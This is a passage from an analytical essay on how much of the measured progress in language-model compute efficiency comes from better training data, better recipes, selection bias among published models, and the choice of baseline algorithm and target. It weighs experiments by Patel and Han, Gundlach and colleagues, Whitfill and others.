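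Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over successive generations. A child drilled for an exam since birth will beat an equally able child who has never sat one, even if every question is new. But the drilled child isn't better at everything. Similarly, Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would do better than Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

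He also explains why the contribution of data is easy to miss. He argues that a model as large as GPT-4 but trained on GPT-3's text would do much worse than GPT-4, but probably nobody has trained one. Without that comparison, observers credit the improvement to scale or algorithms. To show how much labs value data, he cites Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labelling companies with revenues of around $1 billion each, most of which he believes comes from large AI labs.

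Millidge says he is relying on his experience in the field and calls his case "theoretically just vibes". His main example, Qwen3, also changes several things at once, including both the amount and the quality of the training text. Most of his evidence concerns models built since 2022, whereas the headline estimate stops in 2023, so even if he is right about Qwen3, he may not have explained much of the 22,000-fold gain.

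Some researchers who study the rate of progress find his argument persuasive. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of the available estimates published by Epoch AI, Anson Ho says he thinks that data explains much of the rapid progress, and he finds the argument strongest for synthetic data and distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute, a reduction of more than 30 times if the teacher's own training isn't counted. But Ho isn't convinced that the numbers add up, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls it "quite plausible" that data quality accounts for a large fraction of the measured gains.

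Millidge proposed an experiment in which researchers would take a model recipe from 2022 and another from 2025, and train each on text from 2022 and on text from 2025, always with the same amount of compute. The results would show whether performance depends more on the recipe or on the text, and he said he would bet heavily on the text.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

In September 2026, Patel and Han published a larger version of this experiment on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published recipe and one public collection of training text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and differ in their optimisers, position encodings, normalisation, activation functions and initial weights.

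The earliest corpus is OpenWebText, which contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole web filtered with much more sophisticated methods, such as training a classifier to predict which text will improve a model's performance.

Patel and Han used five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Their largest runs used about 50 times as much compute as the largest in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments, but still a tiny fraction of what current models use. At each budget they varied the model's size to find the balance between parameters and training tokens that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. Every model used GPT-2's tokeniser and passages of 2,048 tokens, so the experiment excludes any gain from better tokenisers or longer passages.

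Patel and Han scored the finished models on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, because loss isn't comparable between corpora. They calculated each gain by dividing the budget at which an older recipe or corpus reached a given score by the smallest budget at which a newer one reached it.

At 10^19 FLOP, the gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0× for data and 3.7× for recipes. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. This supports Millidge's view that data mattered more, at least on these benchmarks and at this scale.

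The modest gain from recipes is also consistent with the ablations. Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern transformer needed 1.3 to 2.7 times less compute than an early-style one, depending on how they calculated the gain. Patel and Han used thousands of times more compute than those ablations and covered later innovations, but still found a gain of less than a factor of 4. Their figure excludes the 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and text because they gave every recipe its best balance. Excluding it makes little difference here, since the older rule was already close to optimal at around 10^19 FLOP.

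Some results for individual years are odd. The Pile appeared to be much worse than OpenWebText, an earlier corpus. Its makers wanted variety and drew on 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary proceedings. Patel and Han suggest that little of this helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. GPT-NeoX, a later recipe than GPT-2, did better at the four smaller budgets but worse at the largest. However, it had a lower loss than GPT-2 on held-out text from FineWeb-Edu, and Patel and Han suspect noise in the benchmark scores. In both cases, the apparent progress depends on what the researchers measure.

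Tuning adds more uncertainty. Patel and Han adjusted the learning rate to the size of the model and the amount of text. They used a separate constant for most recipes, but apparently not for each corpus. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, warns about this kind of comparison. In its experiments, small changes to the training settings can reverse a small-scale verdict on which text is better, because different text calls for different settings. Patel and Han checked that their learning rates were close to the best ones at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, but they still expect the true uncertainty in the recipe gains to be larger than their error bars.

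The experiment may also understate what data has contributed. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText can supply in a single pass. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla did, would take more than 150 passes through OpenWebText. The much greater size of newer corpora therefore makes almost no difference in these experiments, although a large run depends on it. This has little effect on the headline estimate, however, because Ho and colleagues counted a larger corpus as scaling, not as algorithmic progress.

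### Fifteen-fold instead of 730-fold

Patel and Han express their results as yearly rates. Compounding those rates over the six years from 2019 to 2025 shows how much progress is still missing:

| Source of the gain | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes alone | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Data alone | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Both, if the separate gains multiplied | about 1.9 | 44 |
| Both, as measured together | 1.57 | 15 |
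| Headline rate | 3 | about 730 |

The measured joint gain comes from comparing the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus with the 2025 recipe on the 2025 corpus. Its error bars run from a factor of 1.49 to 1.65 a year, or 11 to 20 over the whole period. At the central rate, the compute needed halves every 18 months.

Even with better data included, the measured joint gain is smaller than the gain implied by the headline rate by a factor of about 49. If the separate gains had multiplied in full, the shortfall would still be a factor of about 16. On a logarithmic scale, the joint gain covers 41 per cent of the progress that the headline rate implies, almost the same as the 43 per cent covered by the small-scale ablation total.

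A higher estimate of recipe progress doesn't close the gap either. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach derived a rate of about 1.6× a year from the nanoGPT speedrun. That rate compounds to a factor of 17 over six years. Multiplying 17 by the full 12.0 for data gives about 200, still less than a third of 730.

Patel and Han offer several reasons for the shortfall. They may not have chosen the best recipe and corpus of each year. Most of their corpora are selections from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, so they left out synthetic data, text written by paid experts and new sources of high-quality text. Some innovations, such as the extra normalisation steps in OLMo-2, may help mainly in larger models or on longer passages. Ai2 found that architecture strongly affects how well a model handles long passages after developers extend its context window, and an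 experiment limited to 2,048 tokens would miss most of that effect.

The experiment starts with GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so none of the measured gain comes from replacing the LSTM. According to Gundlach and colleagues, that replacement accounts for most of the progress at large scale, and the measured gain from it grows with compute. If they are right, an experiment that begins with GPT-2 and compares models at 10^19 FLOP should find much less than 3× a year. The scale-dependent explanation therefore predicts the 49-fold shortfall, which is hard to reconcile with the view that better data alone explains the gap.

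### Why adding scores isn't multiplying compute

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and from recipes are mostly independent. They took the scores of all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted a formula in which each score is an average plus one number for the recipe and one for the corpus. The formula explained 88 per cent of the variance, leaving 12 per cent for interactions and noise.

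Recipes and data are independent in benchmark points if a new recipe adds the same number of points on every corpus, and independent in compute if it saves the same proportion of compute on every corpus. The two are equivalent only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope for every combination of recipe and corpus.

Suppose that multiplying compute by ten adds 2 points when a model learns from an old corpus and 4 points when it learns from a new one, while a new recipe adds 1 point with either corpus. With the old corpus, a developer without the recipe would need 10^(1/2) times as much compute to gain that point, so the recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.2. With the new corpus, the gain is 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. The recipe's compute-equivalent gain therefore falls by almost half when the data improves, even though the additive formula fits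 the scores perfectly.

The 88 per cent is also weaker evidence than it appears. The formula fits 49 scores with 13 adjustable numbers, so it would explain about a quarter of the variance on average even if the scores were pure noise. A strong interaction between the newest recipes and the newest corpora would affect only a few of the 49 combinations and might barely lower the overall figure. Patel and Han trained each combination in this grid only once, so they can't separate interactions from chance.

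Their joint measurement is a more direct test. If the compute gains from the newest recipe and the newest corpus were independent, they would multiply to a factor of 44, but the two together gave a factor of 15, about a third of that. The proportion is similar in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of the LSTM with the modern transformer, where the separate gains multiply to 21.7 and the joint gain was 7.9.

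Scale could explain part of this shrinkage. The 2025 combination needs only about 7 × 10^17 FLOP to match the 2019 combination at 10^19. If new recipes and new data help less at smaller budgets, comparing the complete combinations will give a smaller gain than multiplying the separate gains. Either way, a forecaster can't treat 12.0 times 3.7 as the total gain.

### Loss on old text

A more basic objection applies to all the evidence from benchmarks. The headline estimate is based on how well models predict Wikipedia articles and old newspaper text, not how well they answer questions. Better data could greatly improve the answers without improving those predictions much. One reader of Patel and Han's article complained that they should have compared the models by perplexity, as researchers commonly do for pre-training.

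Millidge's own argument partly supports this objection. He says that Qwen3 does so well because its developers chose data that resembles benchmark questions, and that Llama 2 may still be better at predicting neglected kinds of text. Training on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions may not help a model predict the next word of an encyclopaedia article. Steven Byrnes takes this view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and in the discussion below it. He has little doubt that better data improves benchmark results and practical applications, but he expects it to lower perplexity on a fixed text only slightly, so he doubts that it explains the eight-month halving time. He cites no measurement of the effect on perplexity.

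The person who started a forum discussion of Millidge's essay had cited Gundlach and colleagues' paper as evidence that data explains most progress. A commenter replied that the paper's first version accounted for a factor of 6,930 of the total 22,000-fold gain without data, which left a factor of only about 3 for everything else, including data. The commenter added that the 22,000 figure might not reflect much of the improvement in data, because it is calculated from loss.

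Alex Fogelson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, replied that their paper doesn't claim that data must fill the remaining gap, or that data explains the wider improvement in models' capabilities. The paper measures gains in loss, and he said that the relationship between loss and performance on practical tasks is neither simple nor well understood. In his view, many specific changes have led to many specific differences in capability, and it is hard to count them all in the same units. Given his reply, the paper doesn't support Millidge's view, but it also doesn't show that data had little effect on loss, because the researchers never varied the data.

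Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish growth in effective data due to better text from growth due to algorithms that learn more from the same text. They say that their measured reductions in compute include both. Data quality is therefore part of the headline gain by definition, but its share is unknown.

Anson Ho notes in his survey for Epoch AI that their fit gave a large share to data efficiency, as one would expect if data quality had improved a lot. But he considers this weak evidence because the share was so unstable.

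Better data should have some effect on loss. A filter that removes broken pages, advertising and duplicates leaves more ordinary prose for each unit of compute, which is what the test texts contain. A filter that favours educational writing may also make the training text more like Wikipedia, but adding computer code and exam questions makes it less so. The Pile's poor results in Patel and Han's experiment suggest that data can be better for one purpose but worse for another.

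A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could measure the loss of the 49 models in Patel and Han's grid on WikiText-103 and Penn Treebank, then convert the differences into compute. They would have to check whether the newer corpora contain the same Wikipedia articles, since a model trained on the test text would predict it too well. If the newest corpora gave a gain of about 12 on this measure too, the objection would fail. If the gain were close to 1, better data could explain almost none of the headline estimate, however much it helped on benchmarks.

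If the rate of progress comes from benchmarks instead, the shortfall is larger. The Rosetta Stone study's central estimate of about 6× a year compounds to roughly 47,000-fold over six years, about 3,000 times Patel and Han's 15-fold joint gain. The two studies cover very different models, since frontier developers also use post-training and private data. Even so, the small joint gain isn't simply a result of comparing benchmark scores with loss.

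Whether a gain counts as data or algorithms also depends partly on how the terms are defined. One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that FineWeb-Edu owes its quality to the algorithm that filtered it, so its contribution could reasonably count as algorithmic progress. Another said the same of synthetic data, because better algorithms produce it. However these gains are classified, an ablation that holds the text fixed does not measure them.

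### What data could have contributed by 2023

Gundlach and colleagues based their factor of 3 for training text on the spread between most historical web corpora in *DataComp-LM*. The best corpus in that study was Li, Fang and colleagues' own DCLM-Baseline, which gave a tenfold gain.

That tenfold gain is close to the 12.0 that Patel and Han found with different corpora and smaller models. The agreement makes it more credible that filtering web text can cut the compute needed for question-answering tasks about tenfold. But Li, Fang and colleagues released their corpus in 2024, and UltraFineWeb came out later still. The headline estimate covers models only up to 2023, so no model in Ho and colleagues' sample could have benefited from either corpus.

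For the period in dispute, 3 is therefore a better estimate than 10 or 12. Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale total already includes that factor of 3. Replacing it with 10 would raise the total from 75.8 to about 253 and leave an 87-fold shortfall. With 12, the total would be about 303 and the shortfall 73-fold. Both calculations include gains from corpora that didn't yet exist, and both assume that a gain measured on benchmarks would be just as large if measured by loss.

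Better data is a plausible explanation for the part of the gap that remains after the scale-dependent gains are counted, but its effect is much too small to replace those gains. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction at 2023 budgets, which leaves out data, falls short of the headline gain by a factor of 6.5. A threefold gain from better text would reduce that shortfall to about 2.2, and a sevenfold gain would remove it.

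The gain from data could depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite research suggesting that the training text helps determine the scaling exponent, so better text could make the scaling curve steeper instead of only shifting it. They mention a 2022 study by Sorscher and others in which loss fell exponentially as the data grew, faster than any power law, when the researchers had a good enough method for choosing which examples to keep. But Gundlach and colleagues think most corpora differ moderately in practice.

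Patel and Han suspect the opposite, that strict filtering helps large models less. Training a large model may require many passes through the limited supply of strictly filtered text, which they say is worse than using a bigger, less selective corpus. However, *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that ten passes through DCLM-Baseline can beat a single pass through RefinedWeb, the collection ten times larger from which it was filtered, if the developer adjusts the training settings for repetition.

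### Matching GPT-2 for $73

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which reproduces GPT-2, gives a rough check on these estimates because it combines every kind of progress. According to figures that Willison quotes, the training cost fell 600-fold over seven years, or 2.5× a year. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, while Karpathy used eight H100 chips for 3.04 hours at roughly $3 per chip-hour.

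Karpathy compared GPT-2 and nanochat on CORE, the combined benchmark score that Li, Fang and colleagues introduced in *DataComp-LM*. GPT-2 scores 0.257, and nanochat scores slightly higher. This result has the same limitation as Patel and Han's, because it measures benchmark performance rather than loss on a fixed text. The two models also learned from very different text, since nanochat's came from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset filtered for educational value. Byrnes says he would be shocked if this didn't play a major role on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

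He roughly splits the saving into factors of 5 for a better recipe, 8 for better data, 6 for cheaper hardware and 2.5 for faster execution. These numbers are guesses that he says he didn't check in detail. Only the hardware figure has a separate basis, Epoch AI's estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by 30 per cent a year, which compounds to about 6× over seven years.

Patel and Han's results, published seven months later, partly support Byrnes's split. They found gains of 3.7× from recipes and 12.0× from data over six years, so they also give data the larger share. But Byrnes multiplies his two factors to get 40×, whereas Patel and Han measured only 15× when they changed recipe and data together. If nanochat's joint gain were also about 15×, hardware and faster execution would have to supply 40× instead of Byrnes's 15×. Nanochat's speedrun techniques may well have made its recipe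 more efficient than OLMo-2's at this size, which would narrow the difference.

Only the recipe and the data reduce the number of training operations, so only Byrnes's factor of 40 is comparable with the headline estimate. Over seven years, that is about 1.7× a year, whereas 3× a year would have produced a gain of nearly 2,200×.

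## The view that the headline rate is too high: selection and baselines

The explanations so far concern gains that the experiments missed. The headline estimate could also overstate how fast algorithms improved, which would leave less to explain. Critics argue that the statistical fit attributes improvements with other causes to the passage of time. They also argue that any measured gain depends on the old method and the performance level that researchers choose for the comparison.

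### How selection misassigns credit

In Ho and colleagues' formula, algorithmic quality depends only on the date. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that, taken literally, this means Anthropic could not have better algorithms in 2025 than xAI, nor could xAI have better ones than a university.

Whitfill argues that labs decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, for instance in small experiments. If so, algorithm quality and scale are correlated, positively or negatively, among models from the same year, and a regression without a measure of quality will attribute the effect of quality to scale. Differences between labs would only add noise if they were unrelated to scale.

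Suppose one lab trains on 1 billion tokens and another on 4 billion, but the first lab's better methods make each of its tokens worth two of the second lab's. The second lab then has four times as much text but only twice as much effective data. In the regression, a fourfold increase in text produces only the improvement expected from a doubling, so the estimated data exponent is half the true one.

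This error also distorts the trend over time. Suppose every lab doubles its training text each year, and better algorithms double the value of each token, so effective data grows fourfold. If the estimated exponent is half the true one, effective data would have to grow sixteenfold to produce the same fall in loss. The extra text explains a factor of 2, which leaves a factor of 8 for algorithms instead of the true factor of 2.

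If the lab with more text instead has the better methods, the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. The estimated exponent is one and a half times the true one, so effective data has to grow only about 2.5-fold to explain the fall in loss. Algorithms then appear to improve by 26 per cent a year, although they actually doubled the value of the text.

### Whitfill's theorem

Whitfill proves the general result for a simplified formula that keeps only the data term. It treats every model as infinitely large and sets the irreducible loss to zero. Taking logarithms gives

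ln L = ln B − b·ln D − b·h·t − b·ε

where L is the loss, B is a constant, D is the number of training tokens, b is the data exponent, t is time in years, and h is the yearly growth in effective data due to better algorithms. The last term is the new one. ε is a model's algorithmic advantage over the trend for its date, and it averages zero. The headline fit leaves it out.

The theorem gives the direction of the resulting error:

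sign(ĥ − h) = −sign(Cov(ln D, ε))

Here ĥ is the rate that the regression would give in a very large sample, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The estimated rate is too low if labs with better algorithms use more data, and too high if they use less. The theorem assumes that datasets grew over time, more data lowers the loss, algorithms improved, and the covariance isn't extremely negative.

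Whitfill's proof includes a formula for the size of the error, which is equivalent to

ĥ + s = (h + s) × b / b̂

where s is the yearly growth rate of dataset size and b̂ is the estimated exponent. The sum h + s is the growth in effective data from all causes. If the estimated exponent is half the true one, this sum doubles. Since the data fix the value of s, the whole error falls on the estimate of algorithmic progress.

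The correlation between scale and algorithmic quality could plausibly be positive or negative. Whitfill suggests that companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because those good at handling data tend to be good at training. DeepMind's Gopher fits this pattern, since it needed much less compute than later public models to reach the same test score. But a company with better algorithms may not need to scale up. If Anthropic can beat xAI's model with a modest amount of data and cares only about having the leading model, it has no reason to use more. Publication could also produce a negative correlation, because a small model probably has to perform unusually well for its size to be published, while a record-sized model is notable regardless.

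### How large the bias could be

To estimate the size of the bias, Whitfill simulated the regression using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample. He set true progress at 45 per cent a year, about half their estimate, and gave each model a random algorithmic advantage. He then varied the correlation between this advantage and the logarithm of dataset size, running 1,000 simulations for each value.

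| Correlation between algorithmic advantage and dataset size | Estimated progress per year | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93 per cent | 9 months |
| 0 (no selection) | 45 per cent | 18 months |
| +0.5 | 16.5 per cent | 50 months |

These rates compound continuously, which is why 93 per cent a year corresponds to a halving time of only nine months.

The simulated bias is about the right size to explain the gap. The small-scale ablation total corresponds to a halving time of 17 months, and the pooled headline rate to 7.5 months. A correlation of −0.5 would make progress at nearly the ablation rate look almost as fast as the headline rate, and a slightly stronger correlation would explain the remaining difference. But Whitfill warns against taking the magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed models differ.

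His evidence that the real correlation is negative is a comparison of exponents. Selection can't affect the results of experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed. He cites a data exponent of about 0.37 from such experiments, compared with about 0.04 in the headline fit. The estimated rate of progress has the exponent in its denominator, so an exponent nine times too small could make the rate nine times too high.

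Whitfill calls this very much a first-pass argument, because the two results could differ for many reasons besides selection. The 0.37 is also uncertain. It matches a 2024 reanalysis of Hoffmann and colleagues' data, but they published a value of 0.28, which would make the ratio 7. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponents to the range of model sizes in their sample. Their usual formula also has no term for irreducible loss. If part of the loss can't fall, the total falls by a smaller proportion than the reducible part, so an exponent fitted to the total is smaller.

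Whitfill's own formula implies that, at least in this simplified model, most of the difference between the exponents must have some cause other than selection. The ninefold figure corrects only the exponent, but selection would also distort the yearly coefficient. His simulation results imply that datasets in the sample grew by about 0.95 a year on a logarithmic scale, or 2.6-fold. Adding the 0.9 a year that the headline fit attributes to better use of data gives 1.85. Dividing that by 9 leaves only about 0.2 a year for the growth in effective data. Since the datasets themselves grew by 0.95, selection could explain the whole difference only if algorithms had become much worse every year.

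### Testing the correction against the gap

Correcting a growth rate changes the compounded total far more than it changes the rate. The natural logarithms of 22,000 and 75.8 are 10.0 and 4.3, so the headline growth rate would have to be about 2.3 times too high to explain the entire gap.

| Overstatement of the growth rate | Corrected gain over nine years | Corrected halving time |
|---|---|---|
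| None | 22,000 | 7.5 months |
| 1.23 times | 3,360 | 9 months |
| 1.5 times | 785 | 11 months |
| 2 times | 148 | 15 months |
| 2.3 times | about 76 | 17 months |
| 9 times | 3 | 5.6 years |

A ninefold correction to the growth rate is too large to be right. It would leave a total gain of about 3-fold over nine years, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain in very small models just from replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer. They describe Whitfill's argument as possibly reducing estimated progress by about an order of magnitude, which a reader could easily take to mean a reduction in the total gain. Dividing that total, 22,000, by 10 would still leave 2,200.

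A correction of 2.3 to the headline rate would match the small-scale total, but it would leave nothing for gains that grow with compute to explain. Any part of the gap that those gains explain can't also be due to selection. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction at 2023 budgets totals 3,360, which requires a correction of only 1.23. Selection can therefore have inflated the headline rate by only about a quarter if the transformer's advantage widens as much as the fitted lines suggest, though it could have inflated the rate by much more if those lines are wrong.

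In his survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a lead author of the headline study, accepts that labs differ in quality and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still believes that efficiency improves several times a year, partly because different estimation methods all allow for rapid progress. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Whitfill's argument applies to almost any estimate based on published models. Ho's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b is less vulnerable, because OpenAI made both models and differences between labs therefore can't explain the improvement. But he still had to use other GPT models to estimate how much compute the improvement was equivalent to.

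Even a correction by a factor of 2.3 would matter a great deal to forecasters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more compute or more human researchers. Tadepalli pools several estimates of efficiency growth that differ by an order of magnitude, and obtains a central rate of 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, with a range of 0.42 to 2.02. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. If all the pooled estimates were too high by a factor of 2.3, the central rate would fall to 0.40, just below the bottom of the range.

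Whitfill proposes two ways to avoid the bias. Researchers could run experiments in which they assign the compute or the algorithm themselves, as ablations do. Or they could look for an outside event that changed how much compute labs used without changing the quality of their algorithms. A chip shortage would qualify only if it didn't also push labs to find more efficient methods.

### How much developers differ

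Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the differences between developers directly. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Their regression divides the differences in scores among compute, release period, developer and a remainder specific to each model. They used the estimated effect of compute on scores to convert the other three parts into compute-equivalent gains.

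Progress shared by all developers raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. Among models from the same company, after allowing for date and compute, one at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

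These results contradict the assumption that all models published on the same date have equally good algorithms. They also suggest that Whitfill's simulated differences were realistic. He set their standard deviation to half the average gain since the reference date. If the average model appeared six or seven years after that date, the standard deviation would be 1.4 to 1.6 on a logarithmic scale. A 41-fold spread between those percentiles implies a similar standard deviation, about 1.45, if the advantages follow a bell curve.

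The developer advantage that Mertens and colleagues measure, though, includes the effects of training text and of learning from a larger model's outputs, as well as algorithms. Some of the compute figures for large proprietary models are estimates by outsiders. Their sample also begins roughly when Ho and colleagues' ends, so labs may have differed less, or in other ways, during most of the disputed period.

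The study provides little evidence about the direction of the bias. Developers whose models were ten times larger tended to use compute less efficiently, which would make the headline rate too high, but the relationship was not statistically significant. GPT-4.5, the top-scoring model in the last period, was also less compute-efficient compared with OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B, an earlier leader, was compared with Meta's other models.

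The model-specific residuals can't show whether a company used its best methods on its smaller models, because ordinary regression automatically makes residuals uncorrelated with compute. If a company did this, the regression would underestimate the effect of compute. Separating developers removes lasting differences between companies, but not this kind of selection within them.

Shared progress of 7.5-fold, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, works out to about 3.5 times a year. This is slightly faster than the headline rate, even though the regression allows developers to differ. It therefore counts against the idea that lasting differences between companies produced most of the headline rate, though the figure changes greatly with the sample:

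| Sample | Number of models | Shared progress between the first and last periods |
|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 2.2 |
| Major developers, smaller half of models by compute | 61 | 1.7 |
| Major developers, larger half of models by compute | 61 | 51 |

The last three values follow from the study's published coefficients, and the 2.2 and 1.7 are not statistically distinguishable from no progress. The value for large models is so high partly because compute affected their scores less than half as much as it affected small models' scores. The gain is calculated by dividing by this effect, so a small effect produces a large gain, as in the headline estimate. In the full sample, all the shared progress came between the first and second periods, and none came between the second and third.

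### The same models with two rates of progress

Even a fit with no selection bias gives a rate relative to some older method. When gains grow with compute, the choice of that method can determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against a dense transformer.

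Nobody has improved the algorithm in either case. Yet with the LSTM as the reference, growth of 63 per cent a year would compound to a factor of about 81 over nine years. This could not happen if all gains were scale-invariant, because changing the reference would then multiply every gain in the series by the same constant and leave the growth rate unchanged.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes concludes from this that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method. In an essay for Forethought, Tillman describes the error as mistaking the growing advantage of one old algorithm for a series of new ones.

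A commenter doubted that Ho and colleagues' method would lead to this mistake, because their sample includes many models published at different dates after 2018 and trained at different scales. If later transformers were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the regression should show no progress among them. The commenter added that compute and date are so strongly correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.

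That correlation allows the error. Suppose the transformer's true exponent is 0.09, but the formula uses 0.08 because it has one exponent for all architectures. If compute depends only on the date and grows fourfold a year, the reducible loss falls about 1.4 per cent a year faster than the formula predicts from compute. The regression assigns this difference to the date, and once converted into compute it shows up as algorithmic progress of about 19 per cent a year. If compute varied independently of date, the regression could separate their effects, as the commenter expected. Giving transformers their own exponent would also help, and Ho and colleagues' data don't rule out that version of the formula.

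*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this approach to how economists measure productivity. They estimate how much output should have grown from additional labour and capital, and attribute the rest of the growth to productivity. Algorithmic progress is likewise the improvement that compute doesn't explain, so any error in modelling the effect of compute becomes part of the estimate of algorithmic progress.

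The large savings are still real if the fitted scaling lines hold at 2023 budgets, where a developer using an LSTM would have needed about 1,400 times as much compute as one using a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues agree that developers at the frontier have received the large gains. But they estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years.

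The dispute is therefore mainly about what the headline number means. It can be a roughly correct estimate of how much more compute the old methods would need to match a recent frontier model, and still be a wrong estimate of how much new ideas improve a model with a fixed budget. Byrnes later made a similar distinction, saying that he wasn't accusing Ho and colleagues of a mistake, but that their procedure has odd properties and its result is easy to misunderstand. Anson Ho also accepts that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a few old innovations. The headline number's dependence on the reference algorithm is a reason to state what it compares, rather than to lower it, as selection bias would be.

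### Easy and hard targets

The performance level researchers choose can change the rate just as much. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) showed this for image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, before they worked on the headline study. They estimated how quickly the compute requirement fell for reaching a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures.

| Target accuracy | Halving time |
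|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 7.72 months |
| 70 per cent | 7.46 months |
| 80 per cent | 6.71 months |
| 84 per cent | 5.35 months |
| 88 per cent | 0.67 months |

Algorithmic progress appears more than 11 times as fast when measured with the hardest target as with the easiest. An old model can often reach an easy target with a moderate increase in compute, so better algorithms appear to save little. It might need an arbitrarily large increase to reach a hard one, so almost all the improvement counts as algorithmic. Over nine years, the halving time for the easiest target compounds to a gain of about 16,000 times, while the halving time for the hardest would compound to more than 10^48, which is too large to be a real saving.

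Erdil and Besiroglu offer this as one reason their main estimate, a halving time of about nine months, was shorter than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown found. Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as the target, which was easy for later networks to reach.

Results for a single target also depend heavily on which models researchers include. Mertens and colleagues tracked the least compute needed to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for lucky guesses. The compute needed fell 50-fold if they counted only models from major developers, but nearly 8,000-fold if they included those from small ones. This method follows only the most efficient model at each date, so one unusually efficient model, or one with badly underestimated compute, can determine the result.

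For language models, the measured gain depends on the target loss in the same way. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM rises from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach.

Ho and colleagues fitted all their models together rather than choosing a single target, which makes the headline estimate less sensitive to the most extreme results. But they assumed that one rate applies at every level of performance. If gains grow with compute, their estimate is an average that depends on which models researchers published, and a sample with more large, recent models would probably have given a faster rate.

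## Whether results from tiny models hold at the frontier

The four explanations lead to different predictions about how gains change between the compute budgets of experiments and those of frontier developers. Gundlach and colleagues measured scaling at up to about 2 × 10^17 FLOP and applied the results at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget they use for 2023. Patel and Han's grid of recipes and corpora stops at 10^19 FLOP. If small-scale gains stay the same in large models, the ablation total is roughly right and something else must explain the headline rate. If they grow as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM appears to, most of the gap between the ablation total and the headline rate closes. But some gains shrink with scale, and poor tuning can make a constant gain appear to change.

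### How much depends on the slope

The estimated 3,360-fold gain by 2023 depends mainly on the difference between two scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with that difference 25 per cent narrower and 25 per cent wider. They did this in two ways and got very different ranges:

| What stays fixed when the exponent changes | Total with a narrower gap | Total with a wider gap |
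|---|---|---|
| The loss at 10^16 FLOP, within the tested range | 485 | 35,860 |
| The coefficient A in the formula | 17 | 2.16 million |

These figures correspond to changing the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to about 0.0735 or 0.0605. In the formula A / C^a, changing a alone leaves the loss the same only where C is 1, meaning a training run of a single operation. On the logarithmic plot, the line pivots around that point, 16 powers of ten to the left of the data, so a small change in slope shifts it a lot at the scale of the measured models. At 10^16 FLOP, the original fit gives the LSTM a reducible loss of about 3.4. The steeper line gives 2.7, which is lower than the early-style transformer's 2.8, even though the LSTM was clearly worse at that scale. The flatter line gives 4.3, which is far too high.

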